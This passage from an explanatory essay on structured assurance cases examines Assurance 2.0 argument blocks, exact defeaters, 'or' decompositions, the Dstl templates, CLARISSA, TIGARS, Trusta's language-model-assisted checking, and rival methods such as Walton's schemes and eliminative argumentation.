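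The published rules have a gap and, taken literally, never let this argument succeed. The author puts the three possible faults, joined by "or", under "the light is faulty". If any of them is true, the light is faulty. But if all three are false, the rules make "the light is faulty" unsupported rather than false, so "the light is OK" is unsupported too.

The caution is justified because "a broken switch makes the light faulty" doesn't imply that a light with a working switch is OK. To finish the argument, the author needs a further claim that every faulty light has one of the three faults. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise that a false result could pass upwards if the subclaims were equivalent to the parent claim, but CLARISSA doesn't allow this because the software doesn't interpret what the claims mean. They suggest using another exact defeater, but here it would state that the light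 is not faulty, which is the claim the author started with.

So an argument by elimination has the same weakness as a decomposition by hazard, because someone has to show that the list is complete.

English also makes exact opposites hard to write. In an example from the 2024 report, the claim is that a bulb "is OK now but wears out", and its exact defeater is that the bulb has a long life. Both statements are false if the bulb is already broken, so they aren't exact opposites. If the case author marks the defeater as exact, the software will infer that a bulb without a long life is OK now. Bloomfield and colleagues say that the case author should justify the negation and may have to refine the claims. Adding "given that the bulb works now" to both statements would fix this example.

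### Decomposition by "or"

Bloomfield and colleagues also allow a form of decomposition in which one true subclaim is enough, but they think authors should rarely use it to support a positive claim.

Their example is a system, S, with two redundant subsystems, A and B. Either one can keep the system safe, so it is tempting to support "S is safe" with "A works" or "B works". The author could then examine only what happens when A works, although nobody knows in advance which subsystem will be working. A and B might also interfere with each other when both are running. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore prefer an ordinary decomposition with three subclaims, which they word as both working, A alone working and B alone working. These can't all be true at once, so the subclaims have to be conditional:

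- if A and B both work, S is safe;
- if only A works, S is safe;
- if only B works, S is safe.

The side-claim must also cover the case where neither works, for example by stating that this is rare enough to accept. Otherwise, the argument would cover every situation except the one that redundancy is meant to prevent.

They also reject "or" for alternative arguments. A team might offer two arguments for one claim so that an assessor who dislikes one can use the other. If "or" joined the subclaims, the team could complete the case by developing only one of them, leaving the assessor without an alternative.

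"Or" is appropriate in a template that covers several possible designs. A template for a light might accept either an LED or a bulb labelled as lasting 10,000 hours. Each installation uses one type of bulb, so the author develops only the branch for that type. "Or" also suits arguments for a negative claim, since one fault is enough to show that a light is faulty. CLARISSA makes authors choose the "or" form explicitly, so assessors can see that they chose it.

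Bloomfield and Rushby don't count this form as a separate block, even though it follows a different logical rule from ordinary decomposition. They do count concretion and substitution separately, although these share a rule. Classifying steps by logic alone would give about four types: steps that need every subclaim to hold, steps that need only one to hold, steps that reverse a claim, and steps that start from evidence. There would be at least 14 types if steps were classified by what a reviewer should check, because each of the nine kinds of decomposition raises its own questions. Six is a compromise between keeping the list easy to remember and showing reviewers what to check.

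### Composite blocks, templates and theories

Real cases also repeat patterns larger than one step. The 2021 templates that Adelard wrote for Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, contain several of these "mini-patterns". One connects a property with requirements. If the parent claim is "the vehicle avoids pedestrians", a substitution replaces it with "the vehicle meets its pedestrian requirements", and the side-claim is that the requirements capture the property. A decomposition then splits the side-claim into three parts: the requirements are well defined, complete and valid.

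This pattern is more helpful than the word "substitution" because it includes a ready-made argument for the side-claim, so an author can't easily forget to ask whether the requirements are complete.

Adelard's full templates for Dstl go further, covering requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors, sensors based on machine learning, and changes to the system over time. Adelard calls them scaffolding, meaning something between a template for a legal will, where the user only fills in the details, and a blank document template, which handles the routine parts and leaves the thinking to the user. It chose this middle ground because autonomous systems are too new for anyone to have done all the thinking in advance.

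Rushby points out that the side-claim of a single block can accurately record when the step is sound, but that the intended context of a whole template is much harder to describe. He thinks sound templates are most plausible for software correctness, where the subject is narrow enough to describe well. A template for "the system is safe" would have to anticipate many more situations.

Theories in Assurance 2.0 are meant to make larger units safe to reuse. Varadarajan and colleagues compare them to functions in programming, which one person defines and others call. Their theory of MC/DC testing, for instance, lists the evidence every user must supply, including low-level, high-level and integration tests and several coverage measures. Reuse works well if reviewers check the theory thoroughly, but an error in a popular theory would spread to every case that cites it.

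### What use of the method has shown

*TIGARS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes a project that used CAE to examine autonomous vehicles. Adelard and City University worked with two Japanese universities and the company Witz, and traced an argument from broad claims about a vehicle down to evidence about its sensors.

Researchers can sometimes prove that an image classifier has "pointwise robustness", meaning that small changes to a given image don't change its answer. TIGARS found that this doesn't support a claim that the whole system is robust. In block terms, the substitution from the classifier to the vehicle fails because a road can present scenes quite unlike the images in the proof. This example shows how examining a step carefully can help. However, the project recommends CAE as a whole, so its experience doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the five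 block types and how much from writing any explicit argument.

At two workshops, outside experts looked for defeaters in the templates for Dstl. The 2021 report often omits side-claims for brevity, which is understandable in 135 pages of general guidance. But the side-claim is the part of a block that makes its type useful, and if the blocks' designers leave it out to save space, project teams working to a deadline probably will too.

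The CLARISSA team built its ArduCopter case entirely from the five types. Varadarajan and colleagues claim that authors can build a whole case "in an error-free manner" by applying theories and adding the connecting arguments and evidence. This is plausible for structural errors in the diagram, which the tool can prevent, but too strong for errors of meaning, such as the weak side-claim about means of compliance in the ArduCopter case.

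In *Trusta*, Chen and his co-authors instead built a program that represents a case as a tree of claims and evidence and reduces arguments to descriptions attached to the claims. A language model suggests subclaims and translates claims into formulas, which a person can correct. A constraint solver then checks whether the subclaims imply the parent claim.

For the 10 ms time limit, such a check could use formulas stating that three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2 ms. The solver would look for times that satisfy all three but break the overall limit. If no formula limits the time for handovers, it can find a counterexample, such as a 5 ms handover that brings the total to 14 ms. Adding "handovers take at most 1 ms" removes every counterexample. For claims that people can translate accurately into formulas, this check is stronger than a label, because the computer tests the inference.

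Chen and his co-authors also asked ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and PaLM 2 to generate assurance cases in several domains, and report that these were 50% to 80% similar to cases that people had written. The models date from 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

A high similarity doesn't show that a generated case is sound. Suppose a human case for a warehouse vehicle lists five hazards and the model lists four of them. If similarity means the share of hazards in common, the score is 80%, but the missing hazard might be that the vehicle fails to detect a person. Another model might list a sixth hazard that the human author overlooked and score lower because of it. The result is also of little use for judging the five blocks, because *Trusta*'s trees don't keep the argument boxes in which an author would name a type.

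To find out whether the block types help, researchers would need to ask two groups to write a case for the same system from the same evidence, one with the blocks and one in free form. Reviewers would then look for faults planted in the evidence, and the researchers could compare how many faults each group's reviewers found and how long they took. This would be much stronger evidence than TIGARS, the Dstl templates and CLARISSA, which are demonstrations by people who developed or favour the method.

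### Larger repertoires

The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued dozens of argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of everyday reasoning, along with critical questions for testing each one. One scheme is the appeal to expert opinion, in which someone argues that a claim is probably true because an expert in the subject asserts it.

Assurance cases often rely on this kind of argument. In the cyber template, for example, expert opinion supports the claim that the developer chose adequate ways of testing an AI system. Walton's questions, applied to one such expert, would be roughly these:

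- How much of an expert is she?
- Is the claim within her field? She may know a lot about testing AI systems and little about criminals.
- What exactly did she say? "Reasonable" is weaker than "adequate".
- Is she trustworthy? The developer may be paying her.
- Do other experts agree with her?
- What evidence does she base her opinion on?

The evidence incorporation block covers all this with a general side-claim about provenance, so an author could easily miss half the questions. This is the best argument for a larger repertoire. But dozens of schemes are hard to remember, and most weren't designed for engineering. Walton's schemes also produce provisional conclusions, whereas steps in Assurance 2.0 should be deductive where possible. Authors can combine the two by keeping the block and using the questions to write its side-claim. Rushby mentions that Yuan and Kelly similarly proposed critical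 questions for authors adapting standard safety arguments.

Safety-argument patterns in GSN contain more engineering knowledge. Rushby describes a set of five for software. One combines the others into a complete argument, and the rest cover:

- hazards that each stage of development introduces;
- requirements that emerge as the design becomes more detailed;
- failures that could be hazardous;
- the reasons for trusting the chosen strategy.

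These patterns remind an author to look for new hazards at every stage, which the word "decomposition" doesn't. Their developers evaluated them in two case studies, but even Rushby, an expert reader, found the relationship between two of the patterns unclear. A pattern also helps only if the system resembles the ones it was designed for, while blocks can be used for any system. Patterns and blocks are compatible, since an author can build a pattern out of blocks and give each step its own side-claim.

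In eliminative argumentation, the team starts by listing ways in which the system could be unsafe and tries to rule out each one, instead of collecting support for "the system is safe". The advantage is that people have to think about failure before they have a finished argument to defend. Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein developed the method from Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that people can establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. Bloomfield and colleagues cite reports, including one by Diemert and Joyce, that it has been used successfully on real systems.

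The exact defeater brings eliminative argument into Assurance 2.0, but as an occasional step within a positive case. Diemert's confidence language supports it more fully. It provides separate ways of combining beliefs for eliminative and deductive arguments, so a team can choose the one that matches how it reasoned. The choice matters most for new kinds of system, where people may find it easier to list ways the system could fail than to state the conditions under which it is safe. They still have to explain why the list is complete.
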